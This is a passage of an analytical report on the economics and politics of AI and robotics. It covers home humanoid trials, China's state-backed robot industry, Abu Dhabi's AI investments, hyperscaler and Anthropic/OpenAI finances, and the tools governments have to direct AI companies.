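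The remote sessions also produce training data, because each one shows the AI model how a person would do the job in a real home. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, calls this a kind of social contract, in which the first buyers provide data and the company uses it to improve the robot. In early 2026, 1X announced that NEO was starting to learn by itself, using a model that predicts what will happen in a scene and turns the prediction into movements. Until that works reliably, the human help is expensive. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 25 hours of help and leave nothing to cover the robot itself.

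The most informative test of unaided housework comes from Figure, another Californian company. In September 2026 it reported testing humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. The robots had practiced the tasks elsewhere, and Figure did not adjust them for the new homes. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An otherwise similar model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behavior did so in 9 percent.

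This is a large improvement, and it supports the idea that a lack of data was the main obstacle. But the figures are the company's own, and nobody has independently reviewed them. A robot that attempted three chores a day and failed 44 percent of the time would leave at least one unfinished on most days. Moravec found that industrial customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck or wandered off.

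Other makers are further from building robots that do housework, or say less about it. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng has put its IRON robot into mass production but describes household chores as a future use, while Tesla has delayed its Optimus four times since 2022, according to Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China*. PrimeBOT, also Chinese, began delivering personal robots in October 2026 at prices from 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000. A few weeks later, the state-run Global Times reported in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* that the company had made 10,000 of them. That figure comes from the company and counts robots made, some of which may go to shops and schools.

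Much of the money for this work comes from investors rather than from vacuum cleaner profits. Humanoid companies raised $3.2 billion in 2025, more than in the previous six years combined, according to Sifted's *OpenAI-backed startup aims to deliver in-home humanoid robots in 2026* (2025). Hope of a mass household market may be attracting some of that money, but the companies can also hope to sell to warehouses and factories.

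### Why homes are harder than factories

A factory can arrange the work to suit the robot. In BMW's ten-month trial of an earlier Figure humanoid in South Carolina, the robot picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding more than 90,000 times. BMW put up extra safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless network, changes that few families would make in their kitchen.

Homes also vary far more. Gulf News points out in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that beds stand at different heights, towels come in different sizes, and people leave things on the floor. A robot may do well in one home and fail in another, so its maker has to collect examples from many homes.

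Safety is harder in homes because a robot could hurt toddlers, guests and pets, who have had no training. A wheeled machine can stop when it detects a fault, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. NEO weighs about 66 pounds, less than half as much as IRON, and its maker has initially blocked it from cooking. These precautions are sensible but limit what the robot can lift and which chores it can take over.

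Households also get less use out of an expensive machine. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years. In a factory that runs it 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, it works 20,000 hours and costs $1 an hour, before repairs and electricity. In a home with one hour of chores a day, it works about 1,800 hours and costs about $11 an hour. People can also do their own housework, which takes time but no money.

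Some households would pay much more for a robot that let an old person live at home for another year, because it could save the family a year of care home fees. But helping someone out of a bath is among the most dangerous jobs a robot could do, so these households would also need the most reliable robots. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households or industry. Shops and hotels could use robots for more hours than a home could, and the work would be less demanding than caring for an old person.

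The International Federation of Robotics found that the roughly 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 were for commercial and professional use, and that most applications were specialized and often needed remote control. It added that the business case was weak in industry, so homes are not the only difficult market.

### What household buyers can influence

Customers can make a company change a robot's price, noise or look by not buying it, and they can also influence how the company handles privacy. 1X promises that a remote operator can connect only at a time the owner has booked, that the software will blur people, and that lights on the robot's head will change color while the operator is in control. Owners can bar the robot from certain rooms and refuse to share their data. These protections are limited, because blurring a face does not hide letters on a table, and a robot barred from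 the bathroom can't clean it.

A single household has almost no say over the model that runs its robot or chatbot. The developer decides how to train it and can change it remotely. Developers sometimes reverse a change when many users object. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026.

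Buyers have even less control over who owns the manufacturer. People who had bought a Roomba from an American company found in January 2026 that a Chinese company now owned the manufacturer. They could still press the button to start cleaning, but the app's maps and schedules depended on the manufacturer's servers.

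## The view that states will plan and companies will build

Supporters of the planning view think governments and companies can drive advanced AI and robots together. A government can take on some of the risk that puts off private investors by investing early and placing the first orders, while competition between firms still shows which designs work.

The early orders only have to last until the product is good and cheap enough for ordinary buyers, as happened with the integrated circuits the US government bought in the 1960s. But ordinary buyers may never arrive, and firms may learn to please officials instead.

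China's robot industry is the largest test of this view. In Abu Dhabi's version, the state invests in foreign AI companies and helps build their data centers.

### From the five-year plan to the robot maker

China began its national robot strategy about ten years ago. The latest version is part of its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. The plan lists "embodied" AI (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot) as an industry of the future. It calls for shared training sites, better models and parts, and humanoid robots that companies can sell. But none of its 20 headline indicators, which include economic growth, life expectancy and grain production, is a target for robots.

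A plan this general depends on lower levels of government to fill in the details. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), thousands of industry and regional plans must now follow it. Shanghai has an action plan for embodied AI, and Hubei province has a fund of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) for humanoids.

Much of the public money goes through guidance funds, which are state funds that invest in companies and try to attract private investment. *Embodied AI*, a report by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, says a new national fund and three regional ones have 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) to invest over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, which robot makers share with companies working on other new technologies. Some provinces and cities also pay up to 30 percent of the cost of developing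 automation technology, or offer discounts to buyers of humanoids.

Companies still make most engineering decisions. In August 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, said it would support firms in trying several technical approaches to robot AI. It is stricter about standards. A draft guide calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The NDRC hopes common standards will make it cheaper to adapt one AI model to different robots.

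### What Chinese factories have installed

China's factories have bought far more robots than any other country's. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that 2,027,000 industrial robots were working there in 2024. The total had passed 1 million only three years earlier.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in China | 295,000 | 354,000 |
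| China's share of world installations | 54% | 59% |
| Chinese makers' share of installations in China | 57% | 55% |

Chinese robot makers supplied only 30 percent of their home market in 2020 but gained share quickly after that. Their share slipped in 2025 because their installations rose by 15 percent while foreign suppliers' installations in China rose by 27 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

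The domestic makers are also much stronger in some industries than in others. In 2024 they supplied every robot that China's textile and clothing factories installed and 80 percent of those in food and drink, but only 31 percent in the car industry. MERICS says that foreign companies such as ABB and Fanuc still dominate the high end of the market, where precision matters most.

Jane Heffner, the president of the International Federation of Robotics, credits China's national strategy for the country's success in modernizing its industry. She may be right, but she leads a trade body whose members would benefit if other governments adopted similar strategies. The robots went mostly to factories with ordinary commercial uses for them. Electronics manufacturers installed 96,400 in 2025, and carmakers and the metal and machinery industry each installed almost 79,000.

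### Why the humanoid counts disagree

Humanoids are a much smaller business, and estimates of its size vary. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported an estimate for the first half of 2026 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported a higher one from another research firm, Counterpoint. In The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, Zhu Kai, who manages a robot training center, gave a figure for China alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reported the highest number, which came from a national industry group.

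| Who counted | Area covered | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | World | Over 22,000 |
| Zhu Kai | China | 23,000 |
| National industry group | China | Over 40,000 |

Most of the gap between the two research firms' totals comes from their counts for two companies. Counterpoint credits Agibot, the market leader, with about 9,700 humanoids and Unitree with more than 7,000, while Smart Analytics Global credits them with 8,400 and 5,900.

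The industry group's figure is harder to explain, because the group did not disclose how it counted. The figure may partly depend on when a robot counts as shipped. Unitree reported in its prospectus that it built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded sales of 5,215, since some customers had not yet accepted theirs. But the number built was less than 10 percent higher than the number sold, so timing alone could hardly double the total.

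The group may be counting small or wheeled machines that the research firms leave out. The definition affects the count, since the International Federation of Robotics found only about 7,000 sales of full-size humanoids in 2025, while other estimates of that year's shipments ranged from about 13,000 to over 20,000. An industry group also has a reason to prefer a high number.

The growth in humanoid shipments is more certain than the number shipped. Smart Analytics Global found that shipments more than tripled in a year and that Chinese makers accounted for over 97 percent of them. Counterpoint also found very fast growth, with Chinese companies in the top five places of its ranking. Even 40,000 humanoids in six months would be few compared with the 354,000 industrial robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025.

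### Who is buying the humanoids

Few private employers can justify buying a humanoid robot at current prices. Chinese models cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, according to MERICS. The brokerage Guotai Securities estimates that they become worthwhile at 160,000 yuan, because a robot at that price would pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year.

This assumes the robot works as well as the person. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids, says those in the country's factories are only half as efficient as people. A robot that did half a worker's job would save 40,000 yuan a year, so it could cost no more than 80,000 yuan if it were to pay for itself in two years, unless it worked longer hours.

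A public buyer can also pay in order to produce training data, since robots have nothing like the huge supply of text that developers use to train chatbots. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) describes a state-funded center in Wuhan that cost 200 million yuan ($29 million). Its staff steer robots through chores such as folding clothes and wiping tables in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Sensors record the position, speed and force of each movement, and other workers label every few seconds of video. An AI model can then learn which movement fits what the robot sees and the instruction it receives.

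The Wuhan center bought dozens of robots from Agibot at 350,000 yuan each. This gave Agibot income when it had few other customers, and officials hope the data collected there will help the whole industry. But 70 trainers, working eight-hour shifts with 46 robots, produce only about 100 hours of usable data a day. The co-founder of a simulation company that works there thinks a breakthrough may take hundreds of millions of hours of data or more. At its current rate, the center would need more than 2,700 years to record 100 million hours, so simulation would have to supply most of the data. Data from one robot is also hard to use in another with different parts.

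Analysts at Bernstein estimate that data collection accounted for about a fifth of China's humanoid shipments in 2025. Some of those robots went to private sites, since Agibot runs its own data-collection centers. In *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*, Chan (2026) cites Morgan Stanley as saying that state-owned companies placed many of that year's orders, which were worth more than 2 billion yuan (about $295 million), for use in power plants, data centers and entertainment. A state-owned car exporter's 90 million yuan order from UBTech was by far the largest in the industry when the South China Morning Post reported it.

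These figures do not show what share of demand is public, because "many" could mean a third of the orders or most of them. Some customers are private. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, says its roughly 1,000 orders include some from coffee chains and hotels, although it had made only a few hundred robots by June.

Smart Analytics Global reports that the share of shipments going to industrial and commercial uses rose from about half to more than 70 percent in a year. Those uses could include robots in state-owned power plants, so the increase isn't good evidence that the market no longer needs the state. Zhu says that fewer than 5 percent of the humanoids China shipped in early 2026 can do practical tasks on a production line. Many of the others may be greeting customers, performing or taking part in trials. Public buyers therefore seem to have supported a large part of the early market,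 and it is too soon to say that private demand can replace them.

### Warnings from the planners

The Chinese government has warned repeatedly that too many companies and cities are rushing into robots. In November 2025, NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao said that a flood of similar humanoids could leave less room for research. China then had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of which were start-ups or had come from other industries, according to Xataka's *China lleva años apostando por la IA y los humanoides*.

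At the August 2026 briefing where she promised a new system for collecting robot data, Li also told local governments to avoid a herd-like rush into robotics, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). On October 9, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines against blind investment and bubbles. The guidelines also called for wider use of AI, including in humanoids.

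It is hard to encourage an industry this way without causing a rush. Once the central government makes robots a priority, each local government has a reason to want its own robot company, even if a neighboring city already has several. According to a commentary on the Beijing news site Qianlong, some places had built robot industry parks before they had a robot industry, while others wanted to assemble complete robots and avoided the harder work on core technology. The commentary compared this with earlier rushes into electric cars, batteries and solar panels, which left too much capacity and very thin profits.

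Those industries also gave buyers cheap products and made Chinese companies world leaders, so a planner might accept some waste in return. But local governments lose money, and the technology could advance more slowly if makers cut research to survive a price war. MERICS says such a price war has already begun among humanoid companies. The wider robot industry shows no sign of collapse so far, and its larger companies increased their revenue by 24.5 percent in the first half of 2026, to 165.5 billion yuan.

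### Supply chains, market size and policy

A rival explanation is that China buys so many robots mainly because it has far more factories than any other country, and that it would do so under almost any government. Chinese industry is not unusually automated. According to The Robot Report, China has 166 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The United States also has more robots per employee than China, although China's annual robot market is about ten times larger. A shrinking workforce and rising wages give Chinese managers further reasons to buy robots.

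China also makes most of the parts. MERICS cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China has 63 percent of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components. Electric cars and humanoids both need batteries, motors, cameras and other sensors, and several Chinese carmakers now also build robots. XPeng's IRON robot uses navigation software from the company's self-driving cars. In Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, more than 700 companies make robots or their parts, according to All About Industries. An engineer there who needs a different motor can probably find a supplier nearby, which makes it much quicker to try a new design.

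But policy helped create these supply chains. China subsidized electric cars for years, and robot makers now benefit from cheap batteries and motors. This makes the two explanations hard to separate, but some comparisons help.

Chinese companies overtook iRobot in robot vacuum cleaners without needing state-funded centers to buy their machines, so good suppliers and a large market can apparently be enough to succeed. But Chinese humanoid makers still depend on Nvidia for chips and training software, despite years of official support for self-reliance. Three foreign companies, Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan, supply 90 percent of one kind of ball screw, a part that turns a motor's rotation into precise straight movement.

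Policy therefore seems to achieve much more where China already has suppliers and customers. China's lead in ordinary factory robots probably owes more to its supply chain and the size of its market than to policy, which has mainly sped up progress. Policy matters more for humanoids because so many of the first customers have been in the public sector.

### DeepSeek grew up outside the plan

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, started as a private venture. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The fund used AI to trade shares and had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. DeepSeek could therefore do expensive research without persuading a ministry or an outside investor, and Liang chose what it worked on.

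The government took a close interest in DeepSeek once it had succeeded. Liang spoke at a meeting with China's premier in January 2025, on the day the company released the model that made it famous. The next month he attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi Jinping. Local governments soon began using DeepSeek's models in their offices.

Up to early 2025, DeepSeek's history fits the view that companies drive AI better than the view that state planning does. Private money paid for the risky part of the work, and the state became a customer afterward. This weakens the case for crediting Chinese AI to central planning. DeepSeek did benefit from the state in a broader sense, since most of its researchers came from Chinese universities, but many American companies also benefit from their country's publicly funded universities.

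A private Chinese company's origins are limited evidence of who can control it now. The Chinese government has many ways to pressure private companies, and a company that depends on scarce chips has good reason to cooperate.

### What Abu Dhabi's money buys

Abu Dhabi also has a national AI strategy, but the leading developers are American, so it has invested in them. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up an investment company, MGX, in 2024. MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Gulf News reports that it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and took part in xAI's $20 billion round. MGX has also raised $49 billion for its first fund, partly from pension funds and investors in other countries, so not all the money it manages is Abu Dhabi's.

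The shares alone probably give little control. MGX said in November that its paper profit on Anthropic was about $20 billion. The whole stake must be worth more than that, but even $40 billion would be only about 3 percent of a company valued at $1.3 trillion. A shareholder of that size can make a lot of money without being able to choose the directors, let alone decide what research the company does.

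An investor may have more influence over a company that hopes for more of its money. In a message to staff in July 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money, but he worried that the prospect of further investment would give the investors soft power and make their requests harder to refuse. That influence should weaken now that Anthropic can sell shares on the stock market. It may last longer at OpenAI, which has not yet gone public and has gone back to MGX for money several times.

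MGX has invested in three rival developers, so it is likely to profit whichever one wins, and it can talk to the heads of all three. But it has less reason to push any one company hard, because a company that found MGX's demands unreasonable could turn to other investors.

Data centers may give Abu Dhabi a stronger position. G42 is building Stargate UAE there, which Gulf News describes as OpenAI's first large data center campus outside the United States. The local authorities control the land and much of the electricity, and OpenAI could not quickly move its work elsewhere in a dispute with them. But the US government also has power over the site, because its export rules cover the advanced American chips the campus needs.

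Abu Dhabi has less leverage over sites abroad. MGX is a partner in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers by 2029, and it joined other investors in buying the operator Aligned Data Centers. American law governs those buildings. In France, MGX is planning a campus with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral, which will get priority access to the computing power.

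Gulf companies may get early access to new AI tools, according to the second Gulf News article, which is openly enthusiastic about the region's role. Abu Dhabi can also earn high returns and attract engineers. But it has much less say over what AI developers build than Beijing has over Chinese robot makers, because Beijing can fund, buy from and regulate the same company. If OpenAI ignored Abu Dhabi's wishes, the emirate could refuse to invest again or delay a campus, but it could not order OpenAI's researchers in California to change their work.

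## Whether private money can keep paying

OpenAI seeks money from investors such as Abu Dhabi's MGX because it spends far more than it earns. If investors stop funding AI companies' losses before customers pay enough to cover the costs, development will slow or governments will have to supply the money.

### Private and public spending

Four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (which owns Google), pay for a large part of the data centers behind advanced AI. Their capital expenditure in 2025 was about $410 billion, according to the Financial Times. By April 2026 they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). They were still on course in October, when *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their latest plans at a total of $720 billion to $740 billion.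 Some of this money pays for things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Stanford University's AI Index measures investment in private AI companies, which came to $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. These totals leave out what established companies spend on their own data centers. They also leave out much of the Chinese state's money, so the real gap is smaller than 23 to 1. Adding Stanford's American total to the four companies' spending would count some dollars twice, because a developer may pay investors' money to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft may then spend it on a data center.

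Public research spending is tiny by comparison. US civilian agencies requested roughly $3.3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, an amount the four companies now spend in less than two days. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended raising the civilian total to $32 billion a year by 2026, which would still equal only about 16 days of the companies' spending. Federal money can't pay for frontier models, but it may matter more than its size suggests because it pays to train many of the researchers whom companies later hire.

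The companies are also spending a larger share of US gross domestic product (GDP) than the government spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Each program took about 0.4 percent of GDP in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Apollo's share is closer to 0.7 percent if the rest of NASA's budget is included. The companies' $725 billion is about 2.3 percent of US GDP in 2026, which is about $32 trillion. Some of that money goes to data centers abroad, and all of it is meant to earn a return, unlike the spending on the bomb and the moon landings. Still, private companies can raise sums that once seemed to require a government.

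Even the $500 billion Stargate plan, which looked like a government program, relied on private money. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Those companies and MGX were to provide the initial funding. Trump offered help getting electricity but no federal money.

### How much cash the four companies have left

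Until recently the four companies could easily pay for their data centers with cash from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion, and they spent $496.7 billion of it on capital expenditure, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same period a year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over. Capital expenditure has since grown by 93 percent, compared with 24 percent for cash from operations.

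Between July and September, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon accounted for most of the shortfall. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after its capital expenditure. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2025, but have since stopped. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion.

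Although the four companies are running out of spare cash, they all have profitable businesses, and lenders will probably finance them for years. But they now have to persuade those lenders and their shareholders, who can refuse. After the companies published their results for the quarter, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion.

### What Anthropic's share sale revealed

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the best test so far of whether ordinary investors would pay for frontier AI. The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to $119.5 billion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors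 had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and other rights to shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of the first trading day, the lower figure had risen to $1.3 trillion.

The sale also forced Anthropic to publish its accounts. US rules require the annual figures in a prospectus to be audited, but not figures for part of a year. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and a net loss of $41.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). For the first nine months of 2026, it reported revenue of $33.24 billion and a net loss of $104 billion.

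Most of these losses involved no spending. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. This and similar adjustments accounted for $94.3 billion of the $104 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

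Anthropic's operating loss, which leaves out these adjustments, better shows whether the business can cover its costs. It was more than $8 billion in 2025 but $693 million in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, for the first time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third.

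Revenue has also grown faster than Ramp's payment data suggest. In October, Ramp's customers barely increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens, but Anthropic's run rate (its latest revenue converted to a yearly figure) rose about 14 percent, from $71 billion to $81 billion. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Ramp may not see all of those sales. Anthropic's own figure is therefore the better guide to its growth, though one good month doesn't prove that the growth will last.

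The biggest risk is Anthropic's commitment to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Yearly revenue of $81 billion would just about cover the first $70 billion but leave little for salaries and other expenses. After that, the payments would average well over $100 billion a year until 2030. Anthropic could afford them if its revenue kept growing at even a fraction of its recent pace, but not if growth stopped.

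Private purchases of Anthropic's shares make demand look stronger than it is, because the buyers include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, which sell chips or computing to AI developers. Their shares carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but some of the money they invest will come back to them as orders. The $26 billion from private buyers is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in AI than the $93.5 billion from the public sale.

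### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so its figures come from investor presentations and unnamed sources, and no auditor's report on them is public. Judging by these figures, OpenAI seems to depend much more on investors than Anthropic does. The table's Anthropic figures also cover part of a year.

| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI (unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
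| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |

On either estimate of its loss, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the lower estimate, from The Information. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports the higher one, from the Financial Times.

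OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from its original forecast of $25 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its revenue target for 2026 is $35 billion, and it hopes to reach $105 billion in 2027.

OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September, according to cash.ch's *Presse* (2026), so by its own forecasts it could get through 2027 without raising more money. But raising money has become harder. Investors gave it $122 billion in March. In its latest round, it cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $15 billion by early December, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). If its revenue does not triple, OpenAI may have to go back to investors just as they are becoming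 more cautious.

### If spending kept growing at the same rate

An increase from $410 billion to $725 billion is growth of about 77 percent. For illustration, the table assumes that this growth rate continues and that US GDP grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation, from $32 trillion in 2026.

It also assumes that the companies keep half of their AI revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. To pay for a year's capital expenditure out of that year's sales, they would then need AI revenue of twice that expenditure. They could instead recover the cost of each year's purchases over five years, a rough guess at how long chips stay useful. The last column spreads the cost of everything they have bought since 2025 in this way and leaves nothing for interest or profit.

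| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP | Revenue needed to pay at once | Revenue needed to pay over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.725 trillion | 2.3% | $1.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.8% | $2.6 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6.4% | $4.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 10.9% | $8.0 trillion | $3.5 trillion |

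OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. This is only part of the industry's revenue, since the four companies also sell AI through their cloud services and advertising. Even so, $3.5 trillion is more than thirty times that $108 billion.

Revenue of $3.5 trillion is possible, since American employers pay roughly $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits, and customers abroad would pay too. But to earn that much, AI would probably have to do a large share of people's work rather than just help them with it. An investor who pays for the 2029 data centers is therefore betting that the transition will be well under way by then.

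The companies' older businesses could cover part of the bill. The companies are on course to bring in about $660 billion from their operations in 2026. If that kept growing by 24 percent a year, it would reach about $820 billion in 2027, and lenders and shareholders would have to provide another $460 billion that year. At least one company plans to increase its spending even faster than the table assumes. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, expects its capital expenditure to rise from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

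### How the state could end up paying

A crash could lead the government to intervene quickly. Suppose investors stopped funding OpenAI and it could no longer pay for the data centers it had promised to rent. The owners of those data centers had borrowed against those promises, so they would miss payments too, and the losses would spread to banks, insurers and pension funds. The government might then step in to protect the financial system, even if it didn't want to own an AI company. In a similar case in 2009, the US government rescued General Motors and took about 61 percent of its shares. It sold the last of them in 2013 at a loss.

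One sign of strain is that the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, fell by more than 11 percent between early October and Anthropic's stock market debut, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Suppliers that own shares in their customers could make a crash worse. If Anthropic ordered fewer chips, Nvidia would lose sales, and its $10 billion of Anthropic shares would probably fall in value at the same time.

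But a bankrupt developer would still have its models and many of its researchers, and a richer company such as Microsoft or Google might well buy it before the government stepped in. A government rescue is more likely if many lenders are in trouble at once, and then most of the public money might go to the lenders rather than the developers.

The government could also enter more gradually, by guaranteeing loans. A developer that would pay 8 percent interest on $100 billion might pay only 5 percent if the Treasury promised to repay the lenders if the developer defaulted. The guarantee would save the developer $3 billion a year and cost the government nothing at first, but taxpayers could eventually owe the whole $100 billion. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" could make data centers cheaper to finance. She withdrew the remark after an outcry,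 and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

Public support for electricity is easier to justify, because a power plant can last for decades and serve other customers if demand from AI disappears. The US government already provides some. That same month, its Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. Guarantees and loans like these would leave companies in charge of the work while moving some of the risk to the public.

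Finally, frontier AI might become too expensive for private investors. Governments can tax, and they can fund things that never earn revenue. But the $4 trillion in the table for 2029 is more than half of what the US federal government now spends on everything. The $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the pending defense package would cover about three weeks of the four companies' spending. If investors stopped investing because they expected poor returns, the government would need some other reason to fund the work itself, most likely fear of a rival country. Without such a reason, it would probably let the spending fall.

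### How the work could stay affordable

If the four companies' capital expenditure grew by 20 percent a year instead of 77 percent, it would reach about $1.25 trillion in 2029, or 3.4 percent of US GDP. Their cash from operations would be slightly higher if it kept growing at this year's 24 percent. The companies could then pay for all of the spending themselves, though very little would be left for shareholders. Whether private money is enough therefore depends much more on how fast spending grows than on how large it already is.

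Private spending on AI could slow for several reasons. Chips, electricity and construction are all in short supply, and Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity. Demand might also weaken. In early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. Developers could also choose to slow down. Amodei promised at the time of the share sale that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. But after a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

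Better chips and algorithms could reduce the cost of a given level of ability, and the rapid fall in token prices suggests they already do. A developer could then offer last year's best model for much less, but its rivals get the same savings and may spend them on training something better. Efficiency would reduce total spending only if customers were content with models somewhat behind the frontier, or if larger models stopped being worth the extra cost.

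Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic has used very little of its investors' money. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the share sale. This is good evidence that a frontier developer can run on what its customers pay. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, which pay for the data centers up front and wait years to get their money back.

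## Whether governments can direct companies they do not own

A developer that can fund itself from sales can turn down public money and any conditions attached. A government that wants to influence such a company without nationalizing it or buying a stake has five main tools. Most of them work better for blocking an action than for compelling one.

### Five levers

The simplest way for a government to direct a company it does not own is to write conditions into its contracts and buy elsewhere if the company refuses them. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted all its AI contractors to permit "any lawful use" of their products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and Anthropic have until 5:01 pm to reach a deal* (2026). A company that can do without the contract can refuse. But a government can also restrict what its other suppliers buy. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department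 Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets an agency exclude a risky supplier from its contracts and from the subcontracts beneath them, so an excluded software company could lose work with Boeing as well as with the Air Force.

The Defense Production Act is stronger, because a company that willfully refuses a priority order commits a crime. It is less clear what the president could order an AI developer to do. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* distinguishes two possibilities. The president might force a change in the contract so that the military could use an existing model for more purposes, or he might make the company adapt the model and remove its safeguards. The second would be harder to defend in court, since the rules for priority orders let a company reject an order for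 something it does not supply. It would also be hard to enforce, because engineers can resign and officials could not easily tell whether the company had done its best work.

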